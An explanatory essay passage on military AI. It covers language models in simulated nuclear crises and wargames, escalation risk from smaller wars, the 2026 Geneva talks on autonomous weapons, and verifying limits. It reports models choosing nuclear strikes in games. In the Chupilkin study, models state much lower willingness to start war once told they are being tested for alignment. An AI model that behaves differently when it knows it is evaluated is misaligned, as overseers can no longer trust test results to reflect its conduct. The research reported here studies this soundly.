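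Lamparth and colleagues also ran their Taiwan crisis with three OpenAI models in place of people. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the teams on only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon find targets automatically. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' choices, so these models were poor stand-ins for any particular leader.

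The models in both experiments are long out of date. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) to lead two fictional nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The two sides moved at the same time.

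In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time, so threats seldom worked as deterrence theory would predict.

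All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times, and only Gemini did so deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but the game's rules occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one. Only that player knew it was an accident, while the rival saw what looked like a deliberate attack. An unreliable autonomous weapon that misfired in a real crisis could cause the same confusion.

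GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This fits the worry about decision time, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Models appeared far more restrained in a later test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

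Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and two players moved in each turn, so a game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would contain at least one (1 − 0.98^31). The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models could lose the game and faced rivals that kept escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with fixed answers.

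### How much the wording matters

Small changes in a prompt can matter more than the strategic situation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a board game in which one side could launch a nuclear weapon and win at once, with no risk of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the games played in English and none of those played in Japanese.

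Touchent then gave the model an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched 93 percent of the time when told to write out its analysis in English, and 37 percent of the time when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most games whatever the language, perhaps because the rules made launching the winning move.

Models may also look safer in a test than they would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 under varying forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3, with a drop for all 20 models, when the prompt began by telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. A Pentagon test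 that announced its purpose could therefore make a model seem more cautious than it would be in a crisis.

A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The advice also varied with the country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, as models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

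### What a game can show about governments

Nobody dies in these games, and the instructions often reward winning. Real leaders have to think about their families, their voters and the people they might kill. Governments have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years and have used them in only one war, in 1945, so the 95 percent figure is not a forecast of what they would do. Payne cautions that this record is short and contains only crises that leaders ended without nuclear use.

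The games are better evidence about the advice a government might get. US officers already use a language model inside Maven, and a staff under pressure could ask a similar model how to respond to a Chinese threat. Mentioning a deadline in the question might make the answer more aggressive. Staff could reduce this problem by asking several models several times in different words, but they would have to know about it and have time.

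People might also ignore the advice. Lamparth and colleagues had the experts and the models play separately, so their study doesn't show whether a model would have changed an expert's mind. Jensen and colleagues want experiments in which people and models work together. Until someone runs them with realistic tools, the simulations are good evidence that models can give erratic advice about war, but only weak evidence that this advice makes war more likely.

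### Small wars as testing grounds

Military AI could also lead to a great-power war through smaller wars. Kempkey and colleagues break this argument into two steps: smaller wars speed up the development and spread of AI weapons, and those weapons then intensify the rivalry between great powers enough to make war between them more likely.

The evidence for the first step is strong. Russia puts Nvidia computing modules in its Lancet drones to recognise targets in the last part of their flight, and Ukraine's Avengers software flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Drone designs also spread. Iran gave the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon versions of its Shahed drone that had been improved with lessons from Russia's use of it in Ukraine, and the American LUCAS is a copy of the same drone.

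Kempkey and colleagues call the second step contested in both direction and size. They express the risk as a product:

risk of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

The instability effect is 1 if smaller wars make no difference, and above 1 if they make relations between great powers worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China have a serious crisis once every ten years and that one crisis in fifty becomes a war. The risk of war is then 0.2 percent a year. An instability effect of 1.5 would raise it to 0.3 percent, while an effect of 0.9 would lower it to 0.18 percent. The paper doesn't estimate the actual value.

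They give several reasons why it might be above 1. If AI weapons seem to favour the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first. The weapons may also leave less time for decisions, and past arms races were most dangerous between countries that were already rivals, as the United States and China are. But the war in Ukraine may be evidence against an increase in risk, because cheap drones have made massed tank attacks very expensive, and a technology that helps defenders should make war less attractive. Kempkey and colleagues also accept Scharre's doubts about the term "arms race" and conclude that the increase in risk is plausible but "possibly modest".

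A smaller war could also draw both great powers in directly. During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts, and none became a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues credit crisis management, which relied on direct communication and on having hours to decide. In their model, the risk depends on how often crisis management fails. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time and AI reduces that to 98 percent, the risk doubles. Better warning systems could reduce the risk by making failures less frequent.

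The paper goes further than this evidence in claiming that there is little support for the common view that smaller wars matter far less than direct confrontation as a source of catastrophe. That claim is about the size of the two risks, but the paper doesn't estimate either one, and its ratings of "likely" and "somewhat likely" describe only confidence in the direction of a change.

The war with Iran could help test the second step, since it gave China a chance to watch Maven and LUCAS in combat. If the PLA began asking companies for different weapons after February 2026, its requests would be some of the best evidence that a smaller war had intensified the larger rivalry. The earlier requests have disappeared from the internet, so outsiders may never see the new ones.

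## Whether governments can agree on limits

Supporters of rapid development think an American limit on military AI would restrain only the United States, because China would ignore it. Critics answer that both countries could accept the same limit, since a war that began with a software error would hurt them both. So far the two governments have agreed on very little, and none of it is legally binding.

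### Promises so far

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. The 2024 wording doesn't cover the information behind the decision, so it would still be satisfied if a president ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

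The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it pledge to test their systems, review whether they are lawful, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and keep the ability to switch a system off. More than 50 had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China had not. Much of the text resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so the declaration required little change from the Pentagon. In February 2026, some 35 countries signed a further set of principles at a summit in Spain, but the United States and China both declined.

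Two appeals in November 2026 were about AI in general. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it. Four days before his appeal, President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI, while Chinese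 President Xi Jinping had called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The Geneva conference

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In November they met in Geneva to decide whether to take the next step.

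They arrived with very different plans, most of which The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) listed beforehand:

| Who | Plan |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a binding treaty within one year |
| The Swiss chair of the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol within two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate first and decide later whether the result is binding |
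| United States | Hold talks for five years towards a non-binding text |
| Russia | No public plan, but a record of resisting binding rules |

The United States argues that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. An army must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm to civilians, whether it attacks with a rifle or a drone swarm. This is true, but those laws concern the choices people make. If a loitering munition kills a lorry driver after an officer has reasonably judged the road clear, perhaps nobody has broken the law. The Red Cross thinks existing law does not deal well enough with such risks.

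Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The first ban might restrict the Pentagon less than its opposition suggests. Directive 3000.09 already has looser rules for defences that fire at objects than for those that fire at people, and the drones meant to defend Taiwan would mostly attack ships. But Türk would ban weapons that target people "by design or in practice", which could cover attacks on crewed ships, so the Pentagon would want much narrower wording.

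By Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is more than three quarters of the members, but under the consensus rule it was not enough. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty and works for the advocacy group Lex International, followed the drafting. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text shrank:

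- Early in the week, most states backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law.
- During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both.
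- By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The final text gives government experts until 2028 to develop an instrument "by consensus" and leaves open whether that instrument will be binding. Russia did most of the blocking on the last night, and Løvold reports that its delegates said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had less need to object, since the result was close to what it wanted. It got a two-year process instead of a five-year one.

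Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less positively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Whether her positive view holds up depends on what Russia and the United States do in 2028, when either could still veto a binding text.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 its delegates supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. They also defined such weapons very narrowly, as lethal machines that operate without any human control from start to finish, learn by themselves, kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once started. A drone that can be switched off would fall outside this definition, so China could vote for a ban and still keep every weapon it is known to be building.

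No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The United States voted in favour of the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, while China abstained. In 2025 the United States voted against. In October 2026, a resolution calling for negotiations got 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions, according to Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*. These resolutions show what most governments want but do not bind them.

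Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to negotiate it elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did that in the 1990s after the same convention had disappointed them. Most countries joined their treaty, but the United States, China and Russia stayed out. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a military threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Their decision gives supporters of faster military AI development a strong example to cite against one-sided restraint.

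### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China discussed AI in 2026, mostly through their economic officials. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two sides had held their AI talks during trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive".

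Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up their work on military crisis communications. China's foreign ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises, and that a dialogue on AI would follow in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

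Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). These topics are closer to the concerns of AI companies than to those of the military.

The most important announcement on weapons came after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which, taken literally, would rule out the automatic mode of the Navy's Phalanx gun. He later gave a weaker version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human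 being involved". This is as weak as the loosest sense of "in the loop", because a general could order an operation in person and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

This was Bessent's account of a private meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a phrase that may or may not cover military AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Within two days of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also helped keep a commitment to binding rules out of the Geneva text. A government can consistently accept a principle and reject a treaty on it, but a rival will notice that the principle can be broken without penalty.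 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Two identical drones

Even two governments that wanted a real limit would have trouble checking that the other kept it. Suppose an inspector visits a hangar with two drones that have the same engine, camera, computer and explosive. One finds a vehicle, sends a picture to its operator and waits for approval. The other finds the same vehicle and attacks. The difference may be a single setting in the software. To be sure that both drones wait for approval, the inspector would have to do three things:

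1. Read the software and understand it.
2. Confirm that the drones carry that software and not some other version.
3. Make sure that nobody changes it afterwards.

An army will resist letting inspectors read a drone's software, because anyone who can read it can learn how to fool the drone. Confirming that the drone still runs the software they inspected is close to impossible, since an engineer could install a different version within minutes of their leaving.

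Nuclear treaties avoided this problem because they limited large objects such as missiles, which a country can't add by changing a setting. Under New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year and use satellites to watch silos and bomber bases.

It is also hard to tell from watching a drone in battle whether it chose its own target. A drone that keeps attacking after an enemy jams its radio may have picked the target itself, or it may be following one that a pilot marked a minute earlier, as many Ukrainian drones do.

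Engineers could make it easier to check whether a government is complying with limits on military AI. The government could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the software. Investigators would not need to read the software in peacetime. After an accident, they could check whether the software in the wreck matched the fingerprint. This would help an honest government prove that it had complied, but would not prevent cheating, since a government could store a second version for use in a war.

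Whether a government gains from cheating on a limit depends on how likely it is to get caught. If cheating is worth 10 to a government and it would lose 50 in sanctions and trust if caught, cheating benefits it only when the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent. That chance is high for missile silos, but for software it may be near zero until the war starts, when sanctions hardly matter.

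Governments have sometimes kept limits even when nobody could verify compliance. In 1995 the members of the Geneva convention banned lasers designed to blind people. The United States and China had both been developing such weapons, but both later joined the ban. Blinding lasers were never going to decide a war, so countries could give them up without losing much military advantage. Many officers in both countries think that autonomous drones could decide a war over Taiwan, so a promise not to use them would be much harder to keep.

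### Limits that need little checking

Some measures avoid the verification problem because a government gains little by breaking them. Researchers in the United States and China have an interest in finding such measures. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese perspective on steps both governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

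Governments could most easily agree to keep AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. A false alarm could cause software to launch them by mistake, so each government has a selfish reason to keep a human in charge even if the other cheats. The Senate's draft ban on AI launch decisions would put this limit into American law. The best reason to doubt that such a limit is enough is that most of the danger lies in the steps before launch. If AI detects the missiles, estimates where they will land and ranks the possible responses, a president with ten minutes to decide may do little more than approve the top-ranked one. A pledge worded like the one in 2022 would cover those steps, but it would require each side to make a promise about warning software that the other can't inspect.

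With a hotline, by contrast, each side can tell at once whether the other picks up. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) discuss the planned incident line and sensibly argue that officials should get used to talking before they need to. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, an accident looked to the rival like a deliberate attack, and a phone call could have explained what had happened.

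But the rival would also have to believe the call, and a government that had attacked on purpose might make the same call. Records of what the weapon's software did would make the explanation more credible, if the government were willing to share them. China also has a history of not answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. As of 17 November, the US and China had not said publicly who would staff the new AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

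Governments could also agree on rules for encounters at sea and in the air. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other, for example by not simulating attacks. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Such a rule might require drones to stay a certain distance from foreign ships, which a captain could check on radar without inspecting any code. The main weakness is that some dangerous encounters are deliberate. American and Chinese forces already have rules for meeting at sea, but Chinese ships and aircraft have still made many dangerous passes. Beijing uses them to discourage American patrols, and drones would let it do so without risking a pilot.

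To guard against weapons that fail by accident, the United States and China could agree that every autonomous weapon must pass trials against jamming, decoys and civilian traffic before it enters service. Each would benefit if the other complied, since a Chinese drone that mistakes an American destroyer for its target is dangerous to both countries. They could publish the kinds of test they run but keep the results secret, because the results would reveal weaknesses.

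Neither government could check that the other had run the tests, however, so one in a hurry could quietly skip them. The United States would also be a poor advocate for such a standard after cutting its own testing staff. Testing that makes a Chinese drone less likely to hit the wrong ship also makes it more likely to hit its intended target, which may be why neither military has been eager to help the other with its testing.
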